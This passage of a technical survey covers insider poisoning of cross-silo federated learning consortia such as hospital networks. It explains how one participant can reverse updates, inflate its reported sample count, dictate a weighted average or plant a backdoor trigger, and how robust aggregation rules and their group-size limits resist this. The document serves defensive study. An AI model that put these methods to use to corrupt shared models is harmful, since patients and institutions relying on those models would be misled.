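# Insider Poisoning Threats in Cross-Silo Federated Learning Consortia

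## What is a cross-silo consortium, and who are its insiders?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with their owners. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes into an improved model and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with phones and tablets in mind, and Google later used the method in its phone keyboard.

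Hospitals, banks and drug companies became interested in federated learning because privacy law or commercial rivalry keeps them from pooling their records, and a model that learns from all of those records often outperforms any that one institution could train alone. *Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) cites a COVID-19 model that was 16 per cent better than single-institution models at predicting outcomes 24 hours ahead, and 38 per cent better at 72 hours.

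*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls federated learning across phones "cross-device" and federated learning across institutions "cross-silo". A cross-silo consortium is a small group of institutions that know one another, sign an agreement and train a model together. Each institution that trains on its own data is a participant. The coordinator runs the server and may be a technology firm, a university or one of the participants. An insider is anyone who acts through a participant's legitimate membership in the group. An insider's capabilities depend on how a round of training works.

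### One round of training

Suppose K hospitals train a model to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays. The model is a long list of numbers, called its parameters and written θ. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) breaks a training round into four steps.

1. Every hospital downloads the current model θ from the coordinator. In the first round its values are random.
2. Hospital k trains the model on its own films, in small batches. For each batch it works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. With 10,000 films and batches of 50, one pass through the data makes 200 such moves. The hospital ends up with its own version of the model, θ_k.
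3. Hospital k uploads its update, Δ_k = θ_k − θ.
4. The coordinator averages the updates and adds the average to the old model. The sum is the model for the next round.

Rounds continue until the model stops improving or the consortium reaches a preset number of them.

McMahan and colleagues devised the standard method for step 4, federated averaging. It gives larger data sets more say:

θ_new = θ + w_1Δ_1 + w_2Δ_2 + ... + w_KΔ_K, where w_k = n_k / (n_1 + ... + n_K)

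Here n_k is the sample count that participant k reports. The weights make every film count the same, whichever hospital holds it. If each hospital makes one move per round using all its films, the weighted average equals the move that one computer would make using every hospital's films. With many local moves per round, the two are only approximately equal. McMahan and colleagues found that the approximation worked well in their experiments and that making many local moves cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

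The coordinator never sees the films, so it cannot count them. In the version of the algorithm in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), the client derives a weight from the size of its own data, multiplies its update by that weight and returns both the product and the weight. The server then divides the sum of the products by the sum of the weights. The algorithm does not check the weight against anything outside the client's own message.

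If five hospitals each have 10,000 films, each has a weight of 0.2. If one of them reports 40,000, its weight rises to 40,000/80,000, or 0.5, and the weight of every other hospital drops to 0.125. A report of 160,000 would raise its weight to 0.8. The coordinator cannot distinguish a hospital that overstates its count from a large hospital that tells the truth. The algorithm does not check the counts, so the consortium has to guard against false ones itself, either by writing fixed weights into its agreement or by sending someone to check the counts.

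### Institutions compared with phones

Both settings use the same arithmetic but differ in almost everything else. The comparison below follows Avent and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues for the resources of institutions.

| | Cross-silo | Cross-device |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2 to about 100 institutions | Up to 10 billion devices, of which typically 50 to 5,000 train in one round |
| Participation | Usually all of them, in every round | A device probably takes part once in a training task |
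| Identity | Each has a name by which the server can address it | The server has no identifier by which to address a particular device |
| Resources | Ample computing power, wired networks, large data sets | Little data each, wi-fi or slower; 5 per cent or more drop out of a round |

This distinction has stayed the same over the years. *Scalability and Performance Evaluation of Federated Learning Frameworks* (2026) again describes a cross-silo group as two to a hundred organisations, each expected to stay throughout training.

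A bad update has more influence when fewer clients take part in a round. A phone supplies one of perhaps several thousand updates in a round and may never take part again, whereas one of five equally weighted hospitals contributes a fifth of every round. Avent and colleagues write that an attacker who controls one client may be insignificant in a cross-device system but "could have enormous impact" in a cross-silo one. Robust aggregation, a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates, may reduce that impact, but by how much has to be tested experimentally.

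An attacker inside a cross-silo consortium is at a disadvantage because the members are known. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that averaging updates does not require knowing their source, so phones could send theirs through an anonymity network such as Tor. A hospital consortium does not need this anonymity, since its members are identified legal entities. They also take part in every round, so a coordinator that sees their updates can compare each one with the same member's earlier ones. Repeated participation also helps a malicious member, which can observe the effect of its last update before sending the next.

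In the hospital example, every participant holds the same kind of record about different people, which is called a horizontal arrangement. In a vertical arrangement, the participants hold different facts about the same people, such as a local bank and a local shop with the same customers. They exchange intermediate results of the calculation, and the averaging formula above does not apply. Malpetti and colleagues find that the horizontal arrangement is by far the more common in bioinformatics. Most researchers who study poisoning also assume a horizontal arrangement.

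### What poisoning means

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through what a participant contributes to its training. Researchers classify poisoning attacks by method and by goal, and any method can serve any goal.

Data poisoning corrupts the training data or their labels but leaves the training code unchanged. For example, someone at a hospital could relabel a third of its pneumonia X-rays as healthy and then run the agreed program, which would correctly compute an update from the false labels. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. A hospital's engineer could let the training finish, then reverse the update's sign or multiply it by ten before sending it. The result may be one that no set of X-rays would have produced. Model poisoning is more general, because an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that poisoned data would have produced.

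Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy in general. If the hospital's false labels have their intended effect, the shared model misses pneumonia and reports it where there is none, for patients at every member hospital. A backdoor aims to cause errors only on inputs with a particular feature. For example, staff at one hospital put a small mark in the corner of some pneumonia films and label those films healthy. The shared model then reads ordinary films well but calls any film with the mark healthy, even if it shows pneumonia. Avent and colleagues also describe "semantic" backdoors, which rely on a feature that some inputs already have, so the attacker doesn't need to add a mark. Their example is a model that classifies all green cars as birds. A medical counterpart would be a model that misreads every film from one make of scanner.

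The terms vary somewhat. Avent and colleagues use "targeted attack" and "backdoor" interchangeably, whereas Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, keep "targeted" for attacks on particular inputs, such as ten chosen images, and count backdoors separately. The aims can also overlap. A backdoor that responds to one make of scanner amounts to untargeted poisoning if all the hospitals own that make. The practical difference is that successful untargeted poisoning lowers the model's score on an ordinary test set, while a backdoor leaves that score about the same. A consortium that tests only for accuracy will therefore probably miss the backdoor.

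Much of the literature on federated learning assumes that participants are honest-but-curious, meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn their partners' secrets from what they see. Such participants threaten privacy but leave the model intact, whereas a poisoner tries to corrupt it. The usual protection against spying is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the coordinator the sum of the updates while hiding each individual one. It therefore also hides the content of a poisoned update.

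### Who holds the controls at a site

Within a hospital, the power to poison lies with particular members of staff, and the software settles much of who they are. NVIDIA FLARE, an open-source toolkit for running federated learning, is a convenient example. Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance*, discuss it from their experience with a prototype network of the US National Cancer Institute, which used it in its first year. NVIDIA's *Terminologies and Roles* defines four roles:

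- The Project Admin sets up the project, admits its sites and users, and manages the server. A project has exactly one.
- The Org Admin manages the computers that one organisation contributes.
- The Lead Researcher conducts the studies, which in practice means submitting the training jobs that the sites then run.
- The Member Researcher helps to prepare a site and observes the study.

According to NVIDIA, each user has a certificate that contains a name, an organisation and a role, and each site decides what that user may do on its machines. NVIDIA's *Identity Security* includes a sample policy file for a site, in which the Project Admin may do anything. A Lead from any organisation may submit a job, but a Lead must belong to the site's own organisation to attach custom code to it, a right the software calls "bring your own code" (BYOC). Org Admins may not submit jobs. The sample lets some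 Members submit them, although the same document defines a Member as someone who cannot, so it seems wise to check a site's policy file rather than infer a person's rights from their role. The server checks the right to submit when a job comes in. Each site checks it again when the job is due to run, along with the BYOC right if the job contains custom code, and rejects the job if either check fails.

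Bottomly and colleagues expect disagreements over the BYOC setting. They describe a consortium in which one institution, the "prime site", develops the model, and its Lead is accountable for how well and fairly the model performs. The Org Admins at the other sites are accountable for their own systems and patients, and they see custom code from the prime site as a possible threat. If they switch BYOC off, the Lead has to ask them or their colleagues to install each change by hand. If they leave it on, the code is stored on their machines, where an attacker who has taken over the site's client can read it and modify it to extract data or degrade the model.

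The BYOC setting governs only code that arrives with a job, so it protects a site from its partners but does not stop the site from poisoning its own updates. The Org Admin can still install other code locally. NVIDIA's *Site Policy Management* provides a folder for this and mentions custom privacy filters as a use. Such filters can, for instance, add noise to an update before it leaves the hospital. NVIDIA also promises that a site's privacy rules take precedence over the job's settings and that the central server cannot override a site's decisions about who may do what. A hospital has good reason to insist on both because it has a duty to its patients. But this design also gives one person a legitimate place to run code that changes the update after training, and a filter installed there could add poison instead of noise.

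### Five kinds of insider

Malpetti and colleagues expect consortium members to try to corrupt a model more often than outsiders. Bottomly and colleagues consider a malicious individual inside a medical centre improbable and worry more about partner organisations. Both judgements are based on experience, not on counts of incidents.

Whoever controls a participant's system receives the full model every round and can test an attack on a copy before sending anything. Under plain averaging, an insider who knows the total sample count can also calculate the weighted sum of everyone else's updates by subtracting the old model and their own weighted update from the new model. In a consortium of two, this gives the partner's update times a known weight. With ten members, the result combines nine updates, and the insider cannot recover the individual updates or the partners' records from it.

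Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that only two combinations of attacker knowledge and capability are of practical interest in deployed systems. The first attacker corrupts data before training and cannot see the model. The second sees the whole model and adjusts the poisoned updates during training. People who run a participant's machines fit the second description, and people who only supply its records fit the first.

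Malpetti and colleagues describe an arrangement common under European data-protection law, in which the participants are joint controllers. They share responsibility for why and how the consortium processes personal data, and for keeping the data secure. An organisation that only runs the server is a processor, whose duties come from its contract with the controllers. These duties concern patients' data, but a participant can poison the model without leaking any records. What it then owes its partners will depend mainly on the consortium agreement and national law. Bottomly and colleagues list the lack of shared accountability between partner institutions among the gaps in current governance.

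An institution that itself decides to poison the model has the widest reach of any insider. Its managers can have staff alter the records, the labels, the reported count, the training code and the finished update, and can make sure the paperwork matches. They know the terms of the agreement and what their own organisation stands to gain. They may also know how the partners test the model, because the consortium governance committee that Bottomly and colleagues describe includes representatives of the sites. Responsibility is easiest to assign in this case, since the institution that did the harm also signed the agreement.

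Which of these powers a rogue employee has depends on the job. An Org Admin can change nearly everything that leaves the site. A researcher who prepares the training set can change records and labels, and therefore the count. A radiologist who marks films as healthy or ill can change only labels, but needs no FLARE role to do it, so the certificates and policy files do not restrict this person. Knowledge also varies by job. The Org Admin can inspect the model each round, while the radiologist may know only that a study is under way. The employee is personally liable for sabotage. Whether the hospital is also liable depends on national rules about employers and on what it promised its partners. The partners will turn to the hospital first in any case, because their contract is with the hospital.

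An intruder who controls the site's machines can do what the Org Admin can. The alternative is to obtain the site's credentials, which in FLARE come as a "startup kit", a password-protected package containing the site's certificate and private key. The Project Admin creates the kits and sends each one to that site's Org Admin. NVIDIA advises sending the password by a different channel and acknowledges that the scheme's security depends on the people who handle the kits. An intruder with only the kit and its password could in principle connect as the hospital from somewhere else and send updates with any sample count attached, without holding any films.

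The software around the kits can also have flaws. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA FLARE SDK* (2026) listed three, for which a patch was available. One let a remote attacker gain elevated privileges by bypassing authorisation in the FLARE Dashboard, the website where a project registers its users and sites and where they download their kits. An intruder will usually understand the hospital's data less well than its staff do, but sees the same model. The break-in is the intruder's crime, but intruders are hard to find, so the partners' practical claim is against the hospital. That claim depends on whether the hospital met its duty to keep its systems secure.

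Patients and customers are borderline insiders. They do not belong to the consortium, but false information from them can reach the model through a participant acting in good faith. A patient can misreport symptoms or smoking habits. A group of bank customers can stage harmless-looking payments so that a shared fraud model learns to treat the pattern as normal. This also affects the labels, because a bank tends to label undisputed payments as honest. Patients and customers cannot alter the participant's code, its update or how it counts its samples, though each extra record they generate adds one to the count. They normally see nothing of the model during training. One person's data among 10,000 records has little influence, so such an attack takes many people or accounts. Those who lie may be guilty of fraud, and the participant may still be liable to its partners if the agreement requires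 it to check its training data.

A careless site can look like one that is poisoning the model on purpose. Avent and colleagues list data preparation bugs and noisy labels among the ordinary failures of these systems. A hospital might export its films with black and white reversed, swap two diagnostic codes, or count each patient twice and so double its reported sample count. Mistakes can affect everything a malicious institution can change, including the code, if a site runs an old version. But the staff of a careless site intend no harm and usually don't know that anything is wrong. Shejwalkar and colleagues observe that untargeted poisoning and arbitrary system failure are equivalent for detection purposes. Honest sites with unusual patients make detection harder still. Malpetti and colleagues note that data sets often differ greatly in size and make-up between institutions, and an update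 from a children's hospital may well stand out among updates from general ones. The institution is responsible for its carelessness, either as negligence or as a breach of any data quality standard in the agreement.

The coordinator receives the same numbers under the same certificate whether the hospital's management, its Org Admin or an intruder on its servers sends the same false update. The certificate identifies only the site, so somebody has to investigate within the hospital to learn who sent the update.

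The coordinator can be dishonest too. Avent and colleagues describe a malicious server that reads every update it receives and tampers with the training, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that participants must trust the server to some degree. One institution can also be both coordinator and participant. In the account of Bottomly and colleagues, the prime site sets up the network and is responsible for the model, so it would hold both roles if it also trained on its own patients' data. A coordinator that abuses its position is a separate problem with its own defences. Insider poisoning, the subject of this report, concerns the participants and the people who act through them.

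## How much damage can one participant in five or ten do?

### Influence under plain averaging

A participant that reverses its update slows a small group more than a large one. Suppose all K participants have equal weight, every update has a length of 1, and all honest updates point in the direction that improves the model. If everyone is honest, the model advances by 1.0 in each round. If one participant reverses its update, the honest ones contribute (K − 1)/K and the reversed update subtracts 1/K, so the model advances by (K − 2)/K. That is 0.6 for a group of 5 and 0.96 for a group of 50.

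An attacker can do more damage by overstating its sample count. Suppose all participants hold the same number of records and the attacker reports ten times its true number. In a group of five, it then has 10/14 of the weight, or 71 per cent.

| Participants | Progress with one reversed update | Attacker's weight after a tenfold claim | Progress with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 71% | −0.43 |
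| 10 | 0.80 | 53% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 34% | 0.31 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 17% | 0.66 |

In groups of 5 and 10, the combination reverses the direction of training. Giving members fixed weights prevents this, and limiting the number of training examples that any member may claim also helps. In simulations of large populations of phones, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting each client's data was highly effective against data poisoning, even under plain averaging.

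Slower progress alone does little lasting harm. A group that advances by 0.6 instead of 1.0 per round needs about five rounds instead of three to reach the same point. An attacker can do more damage when honest participants disagree. Let a be the length of the honest participants' average update, which is 1 if all their updates point the same way and less if they partly cancel. Among K participants, one reversed update of length 1 reduces the overall average to a(K − 1)/K − 1/K, which is zero when a = 1/(K − 1). One attacker among 5 can therefore stall training once the honest average has shrunk to a quarter of the permitted length, while among 50 it would have to shrink to about a fiftieth.

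The average of the honest updates shrinks as training approaches the best compromise between hospitals with different patients, because at that point their updates cancel out. As the average shrinks, a single capped update has more influence. An attacker limited by the cap may be unable to ruin the model, but it can keep the model from reaching its best performance.

### An update without a cap

Plain federated averaging puts no cap on the length of an update, and without one the size of the group hardly matters. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single participant can dictate the result of any weighted average. Write λ_i for the participants' weights and V_i for their updates, and suppose the last participant wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

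V_K = (U − λ_1V_1 − ... − λ_{K−1}V_{K−1}) / λ_K

and the weighted average comes to exactly U. If four honest participants each send +1 and the attacker wants −1, it sends −9, because (4 − 9)/5 = −1. In a group of 50 it sends −99, and in a group of 1,000 it sends −1,999. The extra members only make the attacker write a longer number.

The proof assumes that the attacker knows everyone else's updates. A real participant learns only their weighted sum, and only after the round has ended, so it will usually miss its target U. This hardly matters if the attacker only wants to wreck the model, because a very long update in almost any direction outweighs the rest. However, the coordinator can easily notice such an update by checking lengths.

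### Robust rules and the smallest group they need

Robust aggregation rules either shorten suspicious updates or leave some out. Researchers call a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault, "Byzantine", and write f for the number of such participants that a rule should withstand. The coordinator has to choose f in advance, and for a lone insider f is 1.

Norm bounding adds the missing cap on update length. The coordinator shrinks any update longer than a maximum length τ to that length, without changing its direction, and then averages the results. Shejwalkar and colleagues list no established theoretical guarantee for it, so it has no formal minimum K. By the arithmetic above, a group still makes net progress against one reversed update when K is at least 3, though only at a third of the normal rate when K = 3. A high τ allows an attacker updates several times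 longer than the honest ones, but a low τ slows down the honest hospitals too.

With the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the K proposed changes to each model parameter separately and takes the middle one. If five hospitals propose 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and −50, the average is −9.76 and the median is 0.3. The trimmed mean also works on each parameter separately, but drops the f largest and f smallest values and averages the rest. In this example, with f = 1, it drops 0.4 and −50 and gives 0.27. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) proposes both rules for distributed training. Each needs an honest majority, so three participants are enough to withstand one attacker. With exactly three, both rules give the same result.

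Krum compares whole updates. The coordinator measures the squared distance between every pair, then scores each update by summing its squared distances to its K − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It applies only the update with the lowest score. In a group of five with f = 1, each score covers two neighbours. If the model has a single parameter and the updates are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and −9, the scores are 0.05, 0.02, 0.05, 0.25 and about 202, so the coordinator applies 1.1.

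Krum scores each update only by its distance to its nearest neighbours, which matters once there are two attackers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that if all distances counted, one attacker could move the centre of the whole set far away, and an accomplice could place its update at that centre and be selected. Their proof for Krum requires K > 2f + 2, so tolerating even one attacker takes at least five participants.

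Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates, so it wastes less of the participants' work than Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues use a version that applies Krum repeatedly to the remaining updates until too few are left. In a group of five, it can apply Krum only once. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) presents an adapted version that counts K − f − 1 neighbours and needs only K > 2f, or three participants when f = 1. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues also require K > 2f in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). They describe their robustness proof for Multi-Krum as the first, although the 2022 paper had already stated a resilience result for its adapted version.

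According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select K − 2f − 2 updates, then averages the K − 4f − 2 of them closest to their coordinate-wise median. It requires K ≥ 4f + 3, so a consortium needs at least seven participants to tolerate one attacker. With seven participants, the coordinator selects three updates and keeps one, and with ten it selects six and keeps four.

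| Rule | Smallest K for one attacker | What survives from five participants |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bounding | No formal minimum; 3 for net progress | All five updates, some of them shortened |
| Median | 3 | The middle value of each parameter |
| Trimmed mean | 3 | The middle three values of each parameter |
| Krum | 5 (3 if adapted) | One whole update |
| Multi-Krum | 5 (3 if adapted) | One update, or up to four if adapted |
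| Bulyan | 7 | Not usable |

Meeting the minimum guarantees only that one attacker cannot push the result arbitrarily far. In their standard form, the median, the trimmed mean and the Krum family ignore sample counts. An attacker therefore gains nothing by inflating its count, but a clinic with 500 films has as much influence as a hospital with 50,000. All the rules in the table require the individual updates, or at least their lengths, and secure aggregation hides both from the coordinator.

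### When an honest hospital looks like the attacker

The filtering rules work best when honest updates resemble one another, but hospitals often have quite different patients. Suppose four general hospitals propose a change of 0 to a parameter that matters mainly for children, and a children's hospital proposes 1. As far as the coordinator can tell, the children's hospital could be the attacker, in which case the four honest participants agree and the right answer is 0. But the attacker could also be one of the general hospitals, sending the same innocuous 0 as the others. The honest participants would then be three general hospitals and the children's hospital, and the right answer would be their average, 0.25.

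A robust rule has to return 0 here, because otherwise one attacker could shift the result for a group whose honest members all agree. If the children's hospital was honest, the answer is off by 0.25 and the coordinator has discarded that hospital's entire contribution to this parameter.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, express the problem as a number. Let x_1 to x_K be the updates, F the result of the rule, and S any set of K − f updates that might be the honest ones, with average x̄_S. The rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every such set and every choice of updates,

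‖F − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (the average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over the updates in S)

This means the squared error never exceeds κ times the variance of the honest updates. Allouah and colleagues show that no rule can achieve a κ below f/(K − 2f). In the hospital example, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of 0, 0, 0 and 1 is 0.1875, so the ratio is 1/3, which is exactly the limit of 1/(5 − 2). The limit is 1/8 for one attacker among 10 and 1/48 for one among 50. The square roots of these limits show that, in the worst case, the coordinator misses the honest average by at least 58 per cent of the honest updates' typical spread in a group of 5, 35 per cent in a group of 10 and 14 per cent in a group of 50.

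Actual aggregation rules do worse than the limit. For the version of Multi-Krum that averages K − f updates, Bareilles and colleagues' formulas put κ between 1.33 and 4.43 with one attacker among 5 participants, and between 0.08 and 1.50 with one among 50.

More rounds of training do not remove the error. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a lower bound that Allouah and colleagues restate as follows. Let L_H be the average loss of the honest participants, meaning the error that training tries to reduce, and let G² be an upper limit on the variance of their gradients, which measures how differently their data pull the model. Any method that guarantees a final model θ̂ with

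‖∇L_H(θ̂)‖² ≤ ε

for all data within that limit must have ε of at least the order of (f/K) × G². The left-hand side is zero when no small change to the model would help the honest group as a whole. The floor therefore rises with the attackers' share and with the differences between hospitals. One attacker in 5 raises it ten times as high as one in 50, and if all hospitals had identical data it would vanish.

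Allouah and colleagues also prove that, with a robust rule, the squared gradient ends up no larger than 4κG² plus a term that shrinks over the rounds. Even with the smallest possible κ, 4κG² is 1.33 G² for one attacker among 5. That is more than the permitted disagreement between the hospitals, so the bound guarantees very little. For one attacker among 50, it is 0.08 G². These are worst cases, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that training can still reach the exact optimum when the differences are mild or the model is flexible enough to fit everyone's data.

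Experiments support the concern about unusual members. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits with 20 honest participants, who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8 per cent accuracy. Krum and the median, robust rules meant to improve on averaging, reached 89.9 and 80.4 per cent. Those two scores correspond to learning the two or three most common digits and ignoring the rest. In a second test, 5 of 25 participants were attackers who all copied one honest participant's update. Accuracy was 92.7 per cent under plain averaging, 64.3 under the median and 37.3 under Krum.

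Centred clipping did much better, at 91.5 per cent. Like norm bounding, it limits the influence of each update. The coordinator starts from a guess at the average, limits how far each update may lie from that guess, and then averages all the updates without discarding any. For a small consortium with very different members, this suggests capping updates before trying to filter them, although 5 attackers among 25 is a different test from 1 among 5.

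In large groups, some filters barely reduce accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients holding different data. Plain averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent accuracy. Multi-Krum reached 86.2, the median 84.2, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum 46.9. A consortium of five may not get the same result from the trimmed mean, because removing the largest and smallest of five values discards 40 per cent of the contributions.

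Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, one of two repairs that make honest updates more alike before the robust rule is applied. The coordinator puts the updates into small random groups, or buckets, averages each one and applies the rule to the averages. A hospital with an unusual update then stands out less, but an attacker corrupts the average of its whole bucket. If one of five participants is an attacker, dividing them into two pairs and a single gives three buckets, one of them corrupted, so the corrupted share rises from a fifth to a third. With four participants in pairs, one of the two buckets is corrupted, so there is no longer a good majority.

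Allouah and colleagues instead replace each update with the average of its K − f nearest updates, including itself. They prove that this brings several standard rules to the best attainable order of error, but the step cannot reduce error below the floor. In the children's hospital example, the 1 becomes 0.25, the four zeros stay at 0, and the median is still 0.

### Measured damage in small groups

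*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a small medical consortium. Its model turns MRI scans of the head into synthetic CT scans, which radiotherapy departments can use to calculate doses. Four centres with 79 patients between them took part in all 20 training rounds, and a fifth, centre E, supplied 23 patients for testing only. The researchers corrupted one training centre at a time by blending random noise into its scans at strengths of 10, 50 and 100 per cent, the last of which replaces the images entirely.

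They measured the average error in Hounsfield units, the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Without poisoning, the error at centre E was 107 under plain averaging and 109 under the median. The table gives the error for each poisoned centre.

| Poisoned centre (share of the 79 patients) | Averaging, 10% noise | Averaging, 50% | Averaging, 100% | Median, 10% noise | Median, 50% | Median, 100% |
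|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (19%) | 111 | 122 | 192 | 111 | 116 | 115 |
| B (18%) | 104 | 117 | 223 | 108 | 115 | 111 |
| C (27%) | 119 | 180 | 624 | 109 | 119 | 124 |
| D (37%) | 121 | 207 | 787 | 109 | 114 | 131 |

Under plain averaging, poisoning centre A nearly doubled the error for patients at a hospital that had no part in the training, and poisoning centre D multiplied it by seven. Raggio and colleagues attribute the greater harm from C and D to their larger data sets. The poisoned centre ran the agreed code on noisy scans and did not try to optimise its update to do more damage, so an export fault could have had a similar effect. Data poisoning was evidently effective in this group, although Shejwalkar and colleagues had judged it completely ineffective in cross-silo groups.

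The median removed most of the damage, but unevenly. When centre D sent pure noise, the error at centre C was still 127 with the median, compared with 98 without an attack. At 10 per cent noise, plain averaging did just as well as the median in some combinations. The authors suggest that so little noise may be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between scanners. They also worry that slight, systematic errors in a synthetic scan could pass into the dose calculation, because routine checks mostly assess whether the anatomy looks plausible. They name Krum as a candidate for later work but note that it needs more than their four participants.

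The evidence for fraud detection is thinner. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, used 12,000 synthetic records built to resemble fraud or clinical-risk scoring data, with about 30 per cent in the class of interest. Five of 20 simulated institutions reversed and doubled their updates. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 67.7 per cent, slightly worse than a model that never raises an alarm. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.722 to 0.030.

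The simple arithmetic fits these results fairly well. Fifteen honest updates and five doubled, reversed ones leave net progress of 15/20 − 10/20, or 0.25. If seven of the 20 are attackers, it is −0.05, and Nayak reports an accuracy of only 32 per cent at that share. Accuracy stayed close to its normal level when the share of attackers was below about 20 per cent. One attacker among 20 would be well within that range, and one among 5 would be at its edge.

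A trimmed mean, which discards the top and bottom 30 per cent of the values for each parameter, brought the F1 score back to 0.393, a little over half its original value. When Nayak also added noise to the updates to protect privacy, the score dropped to 0.119. This result matters to banks and hospitals because they may well want both protections, though a test on real transactions would be stronger evidence.

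*Byzantine robust federated learning for heterogeneous brain MRI using multisignal gradient fingerprinting* (Karami, Kebriaei and colleagues, 2026) simulates ten institutions, three of them malicious, that train a model to grade Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. With the paper's defence, which scores each update on six measures and weights it accordingly, accuracy averaged 96.6 per cent across five kinds of attack when all participants had similar data, and 93.8 per cent when their data differed sharply. With four stronger attackers, accuracy was about 82.5 per cent, but this run also had only 8 rounds of training instead of 25 to 30, so the attackers may not account for the whole drop. Three or four conspirators are a harder test than one insider, so the result gives some reason to think that a group of ten can keep a usable model with an elaborate defence, at least if the coordinator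 is trustworthy.

### Tests with 40 or more participants

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports much larger accuracy losses under robust rules. The attackers do not communicate. Each uses only its own data and the successive models that the coordinator sends out, which is the same information a lone insider has. In the cross-silo tests, a fifth of the participants were malicious: 8 of 40 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 10 of 50 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy lost to the stronger version of the attack, in percentage points.

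| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, 8 of 40 | CIFAR-10, 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.3 | 76.5 |
| Median | 18.3 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 19.0 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.9 | 21.9 |
| FLTrust | 1.8 | 8.8 |

On CIFAR-10, plain averaging ended at 10 per cent accuracy, no better than random guessing among ten classes. The filters limited the damage, but a loss of 20 points or more would still make most models useless. FLTrust did best. Its coordinator trains on a small trusted data set and judges the other updates against the result. A consortium would have to find such data and make sure they are representative. When Mouri and colleagues skewed the trusted set in a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 per cent. If no trusted data are available, they recommend Multi-Krum for groups in which fewer than 20 per cent of participants are malicious, which narrowly excludes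 a group with one attacker in five.

Tests on groups of 40 and 50 do not settle what would happen in a group of 5. In theory, only the attackers' share matters, and the limit f/(K − 2f) is 1/3 for 1 in 5, 8 in 40 and 10 in 50. In practice, the median of 32 honest values varies less than the median of 4, which would make a small group more fragile than these figures suggest. The participants in both tests also held similar data, which favours the filters. On the other hand, the experiments had eight or ten separate sources of poison where a small consortium would have one, and a coordinator with only five updates could examine each closely. Repeating the attack with one malicious participant among five would answer the question directly.

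### Backdoors from a single site

Honest participants do little to counteract a backdoor, although the progress arithmetic assumes that they oppose the attacker. In the example of the marked X-rays, the other hospitals have no marked films, so their updates barely correct the error. Under plain averaging, a fifth of the attacker's update enters the model in every round, largely unopposed.

A single participant can implant a backdoor. Raggio and colleagues cite earlier work in which one compromised client did so in a single round by replacing the shared model. The calculation is the same as that of Blanchard and colleagues, with U chosen so that the new model contains the backdoor. In *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe another early attack by a single client. They count it as a weakness that the attacker had to take part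 in every round to keep the backdoor working, but this is no obstacle in a cross-silo consortium.

Poisoning also works on models trained on medical images. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of federated models that link images with text, reports that under plain averaging, models misread 99.93 per cent of images carrying the attacker's trigger on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images from bowel cancer, and 100 per cent on TissueMNIST, which shows kidney cells. With FedPer, which keeps part of the model at each site, the rate was zero on abdominal CT images, but the model was still highly vulnerable on the kidney cells. These comparisons cover different training methods and strengths of attack, but do not show how the rate depends on the number of hospitals.

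*Defending the Edge* (2025) simulated ten institutions that all took part in every round, which is closer to the size of a consortium. The paper's own defence, FeRA, held the backdoor's success rate to 0.94 per cent when the institutions had similar data and 1.93 per cent when they did not, and it reduced ordinary accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points. Under an older defence, FoolsGold, the backdoor succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. FoolsGold flags participants whose updates are too similar to one another, so it is a poor defence against an insider who acts alone.

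## Is it right to call poisoning by an institution impractical?

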